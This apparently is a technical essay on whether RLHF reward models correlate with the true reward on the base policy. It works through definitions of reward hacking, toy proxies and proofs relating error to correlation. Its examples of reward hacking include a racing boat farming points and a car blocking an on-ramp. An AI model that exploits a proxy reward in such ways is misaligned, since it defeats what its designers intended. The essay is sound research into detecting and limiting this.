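# Do Reward Models Learned from Human Feedback Correlate with the True Reward on the Policy They Were Trained On?

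## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly large language models, using people's judgements of their outputs. It suits goals that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a clear summary or a helpful answer. Developers collect judgements on a sample of outputs, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several stages in training a language model, and it mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

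The true reward is the function that scores outputs by what the designer wants, and usually nobody can observe it. Training instead maximises a proxy reward, such as a reward model. Maximising a proxy sometimes produces bad behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, gives the standard example of a boat in a racing game that repeatedly crashes into a wall to collect points and never finishes a lap.

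It is hard to say what made such a proxy reasonable in the first place. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes that a good proxy is one that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference model, called the base policy. It also argues that a reward model learned from feedback on the base policy's outputs should meet this standard if it generalises well. The question here is whether such reward models do meet it.

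### How RLHF produces a reward model

Most later work follows the training recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

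OpenAI started with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. An SFT model like this one is the usual base policy in RLHF.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI then sampled several responses from its models, and a labeller ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers can also ask for scalar ratings, where a labeller scores one response at a time. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale, from "incorrect or unhelpful" up to excellent, but notes that common practice is to train on rankings. Ratings put all outputs on one scale, whatever the prompt, while a comparison only orders two responses to the same prompt.

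The reward model itself is usually the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. With ratings, developers can fit that number by ordinary regression. With comparisons they need an assumption that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

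Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r$ is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$. Two responses with equal rewards split the choices evenly. A lead of 1 gives the better response 73% of the choices, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

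$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the overall level themselves, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. The scores for each prompt can also be shifted separately, because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

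In the last stage, the SFT model generates responses to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. To limit over-optimisation of the reward model, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score as the policy's probabilities moved away from the SFT model's. The penalty estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

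### Correlation on the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues state their definitions for any setting in which an agent in a state $s$ takes an action $a$. RLHF for language models is a simple case. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode ends there. Their Definition 4.1 calls $\tilde R$ an $r$-correlated proxy for the true reward $R$, with respect to the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, if

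$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\right)\left(\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right)\right]=r \quad\text{with } r>0.$$

$\mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}}$ is the base policy's occupancy measure, or how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. For a language model, this is the probability of drawing a given prompt and then sampling a given response. $J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$ is the average of $R$ over those draws, and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. The versions with a tilde are the same quantities for the proxy. The expression is therefore the Pearson correlation between the two rewards, over prompts and the base policy's responses to them.

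As a toy example, suppose two prompts are equally common and the base policy gives each of two answers half the time.

| Output | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, worse answer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt 1, better answer | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, worse answer | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Prompt 2, better answer | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The true reward averages 5, so its deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Proxy A averages 3, with deviations −2, 0, −1 and 3. The products of the deviations average 3.5. Dividing by the two standard deviations (about 2.24 and 1.87) gives a correlation of 0.84. The same steps for proxy B give 0.6.

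Both proxies satisfy Definition 4.1, even though proxy B gives the worse response the higher score on both prompts. Proxy B's correlation is positive only because, like the true reward, it scores responses to prompt 2 above responses to prompt 1. Definition 4.1 uses the pooled correlation, which is computed over all prompt-response pairs together. The within-prompt correlation is computed after subtracting each reward's average for each prompt, and it is −1 for proxy B.

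Definition 4.2 says when such a proxy has failed. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for an $r$-correlated proxy ends with less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens at an optimum of the proxy:

$$J(\pi,R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}},R) \quad\text{for some}\quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,\tilde R).$$

In the toy case, the base policy earns a true reward of 5. The policy that maximises proxy A always gives the better answer and earns 6. The policy that maximises proxy B always gives the worse answer and earns 4. Proxy B is therefore hackable, even though the policy that maximises it only writes answers the base policy would also write.

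Laidlaw and colleagues mostly have a different cause of failure in mind. Suppose prompt 2 had a third answer that the base policy never writes, with a score of 20 under proxy A and a true reward of −20. The correlation would still be 0.84, because the new answer has zero weight in it. But the policy that maximises proxy A would always give that answer to prompt 2, and its average true reward would fall to −8. By design, the definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on outputs that are rare or absent under the base policy.

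### Why the stricter definitions were not enough

A definition of reward hacking needs some condition on the proxy. Optimising $\tilde R = -R$, the true reward with its sign flipped, makes the true reward fall, but nobody would call that hacking, because $-R$ was never a plausible proxy. The definition also needs a threshold, since a policy that turns out mediocre has not necessarily hacked anything. Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy to set both the condition and the threshold. A designer who ends up worse off after optimisation might as well have kept the base policy.

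They considered two earlier conditions on the proxy. One comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a pair of reward functions hackable if one policy can have a higher average than another under the proxy but a lower average under the true reward. If no two policies conflict in this way, the pair is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher average proxy reward can never reduce the average true reward.

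Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choices are deterministic, but hackable if they can be random. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, averages 1.2 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen gets 1 from the proxy and 2 from the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second has the higher true reward.

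The problem is general, because an unhackable pair of rewards must order all policies identically unless one of the rewards is constant across policies. If neither is constant, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Choosing between these two with a biased coin toss at the start gives a policy for every level of reward in between. Suppose another policy's true reward matches a mix that picks the best policy 70% of the time, while its proxy reward matches a mix that picks it 50% of the time. A 60% mix then has a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than that policy, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards give the same ordering. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to stationary policies, where this coin toss is not generally available, and to every set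 of policies that contains an open subset.

Non-trivial exceptions exist for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, but this doesn't help much with a language model, because training can adjust its response probabilities continuously. Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the theorem as requiring an unhackable proxy to equal the true reward up to scaling, and they reject this condition as far too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike, even though optimising the proxy is unlikely to produce behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward.

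The other candidate was a uniform bound on the error, $|R(s,a)-\tilde R(s,a)| \le c$ for every state and action, as in some work on robust reinforcement learning. But real proxies break any such bound. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator with some autonomous cars. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as the proxy, which correlates well with the true reward under normal human driving. But optimising it produces a car that stops forever on a motorway on-ramp. Traffic on the motorway speeds up while the cars behind the blockage wait indefinitely, so the gap between proxy and true reward has no limit.

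Two later papers by other researchers adopt the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as less strict than Skalse's, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a training method on it.

### The argument about learned rewards

For a hand-written proxy, the base policy represents the behaviour the designer had in mind. Laidlaw explains that for a learned proxy, it can be the policy that produced the training data. Developers collect comparisons or ratings of a policy's outputs, for instance the SFT model's, and fit a reward function to them by supervised learning. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that if the function generalises well in distribution (its error stays low on new examples from the same source as the training examples), we should expect it to correlate with the true reward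 on that policy's outputs. That would satisfy Definition 4.1. A lemma in their appendix makes this precise for a reward function with low mean-squared error.

This is a plausible argument, but it combines three premises:

1. The labels reflect the true reward.
2. The reward model generalises on the distribution it was trained on.
3. That distribution is the base policy's.

Generalisation is the only premise stated as an explicit "if". The premise about labels is easy to miss, because a developer can only check a reward model against more labels, while the lemma measures its error against the true reward. Other descriptions of RLHF are more explicit about the gap between labels and the true reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents the link between annotators' preferences and a latent reward function as an assumption, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement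 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does the same for the Bradley-Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, treats feedback as partial and noisy observation of an underlying utility function.

Even a perfect estimate of the labellers' reward might differ from the designer's reward. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. The labellers also had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts intended. Their instructions changed between training and testing. They put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because OpenAI said it really cared about those. On prompts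 where these goals conflict, the training labels did not measure the designers' own priority.

Generalisation is the premise that developers can test most directly. They usually measure it by ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the labels. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched the preferences of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Two training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. So the reward models predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice did, and were only slightly less accurate for new labellers. Ranking accuracy is not a correlation, however, because it ignores how far apart two responses are and, like the comparisons themselves,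 does not measure differences between prompts.

How closely the training distribution matches the base policy depends partly on how a team collects its data. For InstructGPT, the match was close but inexact. Most of the comparisons involved outputs of supervised policies, but some involved outputs of policies already trained with reinforcement learning. The prompts also differed a little, because the reward model's training set included prompts written by labellers, while the reinforcement learning stage used only prompts from customers. Lambert reports that practitioners consider it best to collect preferences on outputs of the model being trained, but that they interpret this loosely to mean the current family of models. Many teams don't collect preferences themselves and instead use off-the-shelf reward models or public datasets that pool responses from many models.

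Defining the base policy as whatever mixture produced the data would satisfy the premise, but it would also change the threshold in Definition 4.2, which uses the same policy. The comparison would then be with the mixture's average output, which may be much worse or much better than the SFT model a developer would otherwise deploy.

If all three premises held exactly, the correlation would be high. In practice each holds to some degree, so whether the correlation is positive and whether it is large enough to be useful are separate questions. Definition 4.1 requires only a positive correlation, so a proxy with $r = 0.01$ qualifies. How large the correlation must be to be useful depends on how hard one intends to optimise, because the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derive for the true reward allows less movement away from the base policy when $r$ is small. Noisy labels or a mediocre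 fit may well make the proxy much less useful without changing the sign of the correlation. The sign flips only if something more systematic goes wrong, such as labellers consistently rewarding a quality that the designer does not want.

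## Proof for scalar ratings

The claim that learned rewards correlate with true ones is easiest to prove for scalar ratings. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a dataset of such ratings. A language model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each prompt, and about 200 annotators in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes. A developer can fit a reward model to such scores by least squares, choosing the function with the smallest average squared difference from the scores. Lemma A.8 of Laidlaw and colleagues shows that a small squared error on the base policy's outputs implies a correlation between the learned and true rewards.

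### From squared error to correlation

The lemma's assumption is that the mean squared error between the true reward $R$ and the learned reward $\tilde R$, over the base policy's outputs, is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\tilde R)^2\big]\le \varepsilon\,\sigma_R^2.$$

Its conclusion is that $r \ge 1-\varepsilon$. For the proof, let $m$ and $\tilde m$ be the averages of the two rewards under the base policy. Expanding the square gives

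$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\tilde R)^2\big]=(m-\tilde m)^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\tilde R).$$

The first term on the right can't be negative, so dropping it and rearranging leaves

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\tilde R)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2 .$$

Laidlaw and colleagues next replace $\sigma_{\tilde R}^2$ with the smaller quantity $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma_{\tilde R}^2$. The correlation is the covariance divided by $\sigma_R\sigma_{\tilde R}$, so

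$$r\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_{\tilde R}^2}{2\,\sigma_R\,\sigma_{\tilde R}}\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon .$$

The last step holds because $a^2+b^2\ge 2ab$ for any two numbers, which is another way of writing $(a-b)^2\ge 0$.

The replacement of $\sigma_{\tilde R}^2$ gives away more than it needs to. Applying $a^2+b^2\ge 2ab$ one line earlier, with $a=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma_R$ and $b=\sigma_{\tilde R}$, gives

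$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\tilde R)\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\;\sigma_R\,\sigma_{\tilde R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r\ \ge\ \sqrt{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.19$, the lemma guarantees a correlation of 0.81 and the sharper bound guarantees 0.90. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the figures are 0.50 and 0.71.

No better bound in terms of $\varepsilon$ alone is possible, because some learned rewards attain this one exactly. They have the same average as the true reward, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma_R$, and a mean squared error of $\varepsilon\sigma_R^2$. Proxy A from the earlier toy example becomes one of them if we add 2 to each of its scores to correct the average. Its scores are then 3, 5, 4 and 8, and the true rewards are 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a variance of 5. The mean squared error is 1.5, so $\varepsilon=0.3$. The lemma guarantees a correlation of at least 0.70, while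 the sharper bound gives 0.84, which is the actual correlation.

A good least-squares fit also produces the equality case. A reward model can't distinguish every pair of outputs, so its best prediction is the average true reward of the outputs it confuses. Its scores then vary less than the true reward, by exactly the factor in the equality case. So we should expect a well-fitted model with $\varepsilon=0.19$ to have a correlation of 0.90, which is also the worst case.

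### Why the variance of the true reward matters

Whether an error is small or large depends on how much the base policy's outputs differ in quality. Suppose a reward model is typically off by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so its mean squared error is 0.09.

| Standard deviation of the true reward | ε | Lemma A.8 | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
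| 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a model that scores every response with the average true reward would do equally well. A constant score doesn't correlate with anything, so the lemma can't guarantee a correlation in this case. The quantity $1-\varepsilon$ is a standard measure of forecasting skill called the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. As *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (2026) explains, it equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the mean.

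When $\varepsilon$ is slightly above 1, it does not determine even the sign of the correlation. For example, a model could score each output at the average true reward minus 1% of the output's true deviation from that average. Its $\varepsilon$ would be about 1.02, barely worse than always predicting the average, but its correlation with the true reward would be −1.

This matters for RLHF because supervised fine-tuning may leave a policy whose responses are all of similar quality. A developer who tests the reward model on responses from both weak and strong models will see a wide spread of quality and a high correlation. If the spread is 1 point in that pool and 0.5 for the SFT model, the same typical error of 0.3 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.95 on the pool but only 0.80 on the SFT model's own responses. Definition 4.1 concerns the correlation on the SFT model's responses, because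 the SFT model is the base policy.

Part of that variance may come from differences between prompts. In the toy example, proxy B ranks both pairs of answers in the wrong order. But if we add 1 to its scores, its $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, and the sharper bound correctly guarantees a pooled correlation of at least 0.45.

Guaranteeing a within-prompt correlation requires a smaller error. If a share $w$ of the true reward's variance lies within prompts and $\varepsilon$ is below $w$, subtracting each prompt's averages and repeating the proof gives a within-prompt correlation of at least $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/w}$. In the toy example $w$ is 0.2, but it seems to be larger for real ratings. *Poolwise* (2026), an evaluation of reward models, puts the between-prompt share of the variance in human helpfulness ratings at 0.24 for HelpSteer and 0.02 for its successor, described in *HelpSteer2* (2024). If the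 true reward varies in the same proportions, $w$ is 0.76 for the first dataset and 0.98 for the second, so $\varepsilon=0.19$ guarantees within-prompt correlations of 0.87 and 0.90.

### A high correlation does not require a small error

The converse of the lemma is false. Multiplying the true reward by 10 gives a proxy with a correlation of 1, but in the toy example its squared error is 486 times the variance of the true reward. Proxy A's original scores are a less extreme case, with a correlation of 0.84 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1.1. Neither change affects which policy has the highest average reward, so squared error penalises differences that wouldn't matter for unregularised optimisation.

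Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, separate these effects by writing the error as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\tilde R)^2\big]=(m-\tilde m)^2+(\sigma_R-\sigma_{\tilde R})^2+2\,\sigma_R\,\sigma_{\tilde R}\,(1-r).$$

Training can shrink the first two terms by matching the average and the spread, without improving $r$. When Yan and colleagues trained Transformers on eight standard regression datasets, the correlation levelled off while the squared error was still falling. A falling error raises the guaranteed minimum for the correlation, but not necessarily the correlation itself.

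The problem disappears if one first chooses the constants $a$ and $b$ that make $a+b\tilde R$ the closest fit to $R$. The remaining squared error is then exactly $(1-r^2)\sigma_R^2$. If the correlation is positive, it equals $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$, so for a given $\sigma_R^2$ the squared error and the correlation can each be computed from the other.

### Noise in the ratings

Nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ directly, because the true reward is unobserved. What a developer has is a rating $Y=R+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the rater's error. Suppose the errors are unbiased, meaning that they average zero for every output, and have variance $\tau^2$. On held-out ratings, which played no part in the fitting, the cross term vanishes and

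$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\tilde R)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-\tilde R)^2\big]+\tau^2 .$$

Noise therefore adds the same amount to every reward model's held-out error. It doesn't change the correlation between a given reward model and the true reward, since $\eta$ appears in neither.

Noise in the ratings can make $\varepsilon$ look much larger than it is. *Poolwise* compares each HelpSteer2 annotator with the others and reports a single-rater reliability of 0.62 for helpfulness. If this means that 62% of the variance in single ratings reflects the true reward and 38% is noise, a reward model with $\varepsilon=0.19$ would leave half of the ratings' variance unexplained (0.19 × 0.62 + 0.38 ≈ 0.50). Someone who mistook the ratings for the true reward would compute $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a guaranteed correlation of 0.71 instead of the correct 0.90. Even a perfect reward model would have a correlation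 of only 0.79 with single ratings.

With repeated ratings of the same outputs, developers can estimate the noise and subtract it. Here (0.50 − 0.38) / 0.62 recovers 0.19. Developers can therefore estimate a lower bound for $r$ from data, whereas *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* treats $r$ as a setting for the developer to choose, on the grounds that the true reward is hidden. But the estimate is valid only if the errors are unbiased. If annotators all make the same mistake, their ratings agree, so the calculation counts the mistake as true reward.

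Unbiasedness is a strong assumption. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters can't overrate a response that deserves a 4, so their errors on it average zero only if every rater gives it a 4. The assumption is safest when the designer defines the true reward as the average rating that the whole population of raters would give.

Quality control can make labels less noisy but also bias them as estimates of average opinion. HelpSteer2 collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most. It also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If five raters give 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, their average is 2.4, but the three ratings that agree most average 4.

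### What learning theory gives

Held-out ratings measure the error of a finished reward model. Learning theory addresses why least squares should produce a small error in the first place. For any candidate function $f$, unbiased noise cancels when one compares its expected loss with that of the true reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-R)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-R)^2\big].$$

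With unlimited ratings, least squares would therefore find the true reward, if the true reward is among the candidates. With $n$ ratings, noise still causes mistakes, but their size has a limit. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a bound that covers this case. Suppose the outputs are independent draws from the base policy, the set of candidates $\mathcal F$ is finite and contains the true reward, and all ratings and predictions lie between $-V$ and $V$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted reward $\hat R$ satisfies

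$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R-R)^2\big]\ \le\ C\,V^2\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}$$

for a fixed constant $C$. The error falls in proportion to $1/n$, and not the slower $1/\sqrt n$, because the random variation in the loss difference shrinks as a candidate gets closer to the truth. A poor candidate may have a noisy loss, but it also has a large disadvantage for the data to reveal.

Dividing by $\sigma_R^2$ gives a bound on $\varepsilon$ that again depends on the variance of the true reward under the base policy. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the number of ratings needed for the same $\varepsilon$.

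The bound is far too loose to be useful for guaranteeing a modern reward model's accuracy. Working through the proof gives a constant of about 43. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, $\log|\mathcal F|$ is about 78 billion. On a scale from −2 to 2, if the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, guaranteeing $\varepsilon=0.19$ would take about 70 trillion ratings. Reward models generalise from vastly fewer, for reasons that counting possible parameter settings doesn't capture. In practice, evidence that $\varepsilon$ is small has to come from held-out ratings.

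Laidlaw and colleagues cite Koltchinskii (2006), *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization*, for the claim that least squares achieves a small error. Koltchinskii's bounds apply to infinite sets of functions and don't require the set to contain the true function. They limit the excess risk, which is how much worse the fitted function is than the best function in the set. The method starts with a crude bound, which confines the fitted function to a smaller set of good candidates. Losses within that set fluctuate less, which gives a tighter bound and a still smaller set, and the argument repeats until the bound stops improving. For linear regression with $d$ parameters, *Robust linear least squares regression* (2010) gives a typical excess risk of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor.

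A small excess risk is not enough for Lemma A.8, because the best function the reward model can represent may still predict the true reward poorly. If that function explains at most half of the true reward's variance, $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.5 or above no matter how many ratings the developer buys, and the guaranteed correlation stays at or below 0.71. These results also assume independent examples, but four responses to the same prompt are not independent draws of prompt and response, so 40,000 ratings collected this way may be less informative than 40,000 ratings on separate prompts.

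The argument works for ratings if their errors are unbiased, the reward model is flexible enough, and the base policy's outputs vary enough in quality. But most RLHF data consists of comparisons, which do not directly give a squared error relative to the true reward.

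## Proof for preference comparisons

A reward model can fit preference comparisons perfectly and still not satisfy Definition 4.1. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not determine each prompt's overall score level, and the pooled correlation depends on those levels. Comparisons can still guarantee a high within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation that matters for single-turn RLHF.

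### Why comparisons cannot fix the pooled correlation

The Bradley-Terry probability for two responses to the same prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every reward for a prompt $x$ therefore doesn't change the probability, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, states this result as a proposition. The original and shifted rewards have the same loss on every dataset of same-prompt comparisons, so more data of this kind can't distinguish them.

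In the following example, the two prompts are equally common and the base policy gives each answer half the time.

| Output | True reward | Learned reward | Prompt-only proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, worse answer | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prompt A, better answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Prompt B, worse answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt B, better answer | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The learned reward ranks the answers correctly in both comparisons and gets the size of each gap right. It therefore predicts the exact probability that labellers choose the better answer (73%), and no other reward has a lower expected loss. But its pooled correlation with the true reward is strongly negative. The true rewards deviate from their average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the learned rewards deviate from theirs by 4.5, 5.5, −5.5 and −4.5. The products of these paired deviations average −4.75. Dividing by both standard deviations,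 1.12 and 5.02, gives a correlation of −0.85.

The pooled correlation mixes two kinds of agreement. Let $b$ be the share of the true reward's variance that lies between prompts and $w=1-b$ the share within prompts, with $\tilde b$ and $\tilde w$ for the learned reward. Then

$$r_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{b\,\tilde b}\;r_{\text{between}}+\sqrt{w\,\tilde w}\;r_{\text{within}},$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the two rewards' prompt averages. In the example, $r_{\text{within}}$ is 1 and $r_{\text{between}}$ is −1. Since 80% of the true reward's variance and 99% of the learned reward's variance lie between prompts, the second correlation dominates.

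Depending on its prompt constants, a learned reward that gets every within-prompt difference right can have any pooled correlation above $-\sqrt b$, up to and including 1. In the example, this lower limit is −0.89. If the true reward had the same $b$ as the human helpfulness ratings that *Poolwise* analyses, the limit would be −0.49 for HelpSteer ($b=0.24$) and −0.14 for HelpSteer2 ($b=0.02$).

The correlation can be negative only if the prompt constants are negatively correlated with the true reward. Constants that are uncorrelated with it only move the correlation toward zero. For example, if their variance is three times the true reward's variance, a model with perfect within-prompt differences has a pooled correlation of 0.5.

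Real reward models seem to have prompt levels that are informative but too variable. On HelpSteer, *Poolwise* found correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 between models' average scores for a prompt and the average human ratings. To test the effect of removing the levels, it subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt, which preserves the order within every prompt. It then kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts. The average helpfulness of the selected responses, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points for three models trained on comparisons and by 0.07 to 0.15 points for three trained on ratings. So the comparison-trained models had useful prompt levels even though their loss did not require any. A likely reason is that a single network scores all prompts. If it learns to score correct answers above incorrect ones within each prompt,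 it will probably also give higher average scores to prompts that the base policy usually answers correctly.

On HelpSteer2, however, 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores lay between prompts, but roughly none of the variance in the human ratings did. If none of the true reward's variance lies between prompts, the formula above reduces to $r_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\tilde w}\,r_{\text{within}}$. The pooled correlation would then be 0.60 to 0.81 times the within-prompt correlation.

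### Proxies that only recognise easy prompts

The last column of the table shows the reverse case. The prompt-only proxy assigns 0 to both answers to prompt A and 1 to both answers to prompt B, so it reflects the base policy's better performance on prompt B but doesn't distinguish good from bad answers to the same prompt. Its pooled correlation with the true reward is 0.89, yet it predicts comparisons no better than chance, with a log loss of 0.69 against 0.58 for the learned reward. In general, a proxy that equals each prompt's average true reward has a pooled correlation of $\sqrt b$ and contains no information about which response to prefer.

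In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured a milder version of this problem. The proxy was GPT-5 prompted to score responses from 0 to 100, rather than a trained reward model. It scored four responses, from several Llama models, to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27. About 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of that in the reference scores lay between prompts. By the formula, agreement within prompts therefore contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47.

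Because the within-prompt correlation was weak, picking the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved just 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have. Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%. (These figures are for choosing between two responses, and some deliberately easy pairs inflate them.) Direct comparison can therefore extract within-prompt information that separate ratings miss.

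### From log loss to within-prompt correlation

For ratings, Lemma A.8 turns a small squared error into a high correlation. Comparisons give a log loss instead, so the proof needs an extra step. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The Bradley-Terry model is true, and the reward in it is the true reward $R$.
2. Each pair consists of two independent draws from the base policy for the same prompt.
3. Within a prompt, no two responses differ by more than $D$, under either the true or the learned reward.
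4. The learned reward has a small excess log loss $\mathcal E$ on new pairs. This is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the true reward, which is the lowest possible.
5. The true reward varies within prompts, with an average within-prompt variance $\sigma_w^2$ above zero.

Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in reward between two responses and $\tilde\Delta$ the learned difference. A labeller picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the expected loss on this pair is

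$$\log\big(1+e^{\tilde\Delta}\big)-\sigma(\Delta)\,\tilde\Delta .$$

Its slope with respect to $\tilde\Delta$ is $\sigma(\tilde\Delta)-\sigma(\Delta)$, which is zero when the learned difference is correct. Its curvature is $\sigma(\tilde\Delta)(1-\sigma(\tilde\Delta))$. By Taylor's theorem, the excess loss on the pair is therefore

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\xi)\big(1-\sigma(\xi)\big)\,(\tilde\Delta-\Delta)^2$$

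for some $\xi$ between $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$. The curvature is smallest for the largest gaps, so assumption 3 keeps it at or above

$$\kappa_D=\sigma(D)\big(1-\sigma(D)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^{D}+e^{-D}} .$$

Averaging over pairs gives a bound on the squared error in reward differences:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde\Delta-\Delta)^2\big]\le \frac{2\,\mathcal E}{\kappa_D}.$$

Let $e(x,y)=\tilde R(x,y)-R(x,y)$ be the error in the learned reward. The error in the reward difference between two responses is $e(x,y_1)-e(x,y_2)$, so any error shared by all responses to a prompt cancels. The expected squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance. The left-hand side is therefore twice the average within-prompt variance of the error, and that average is at most $\mathcal E/\kappa_D$.

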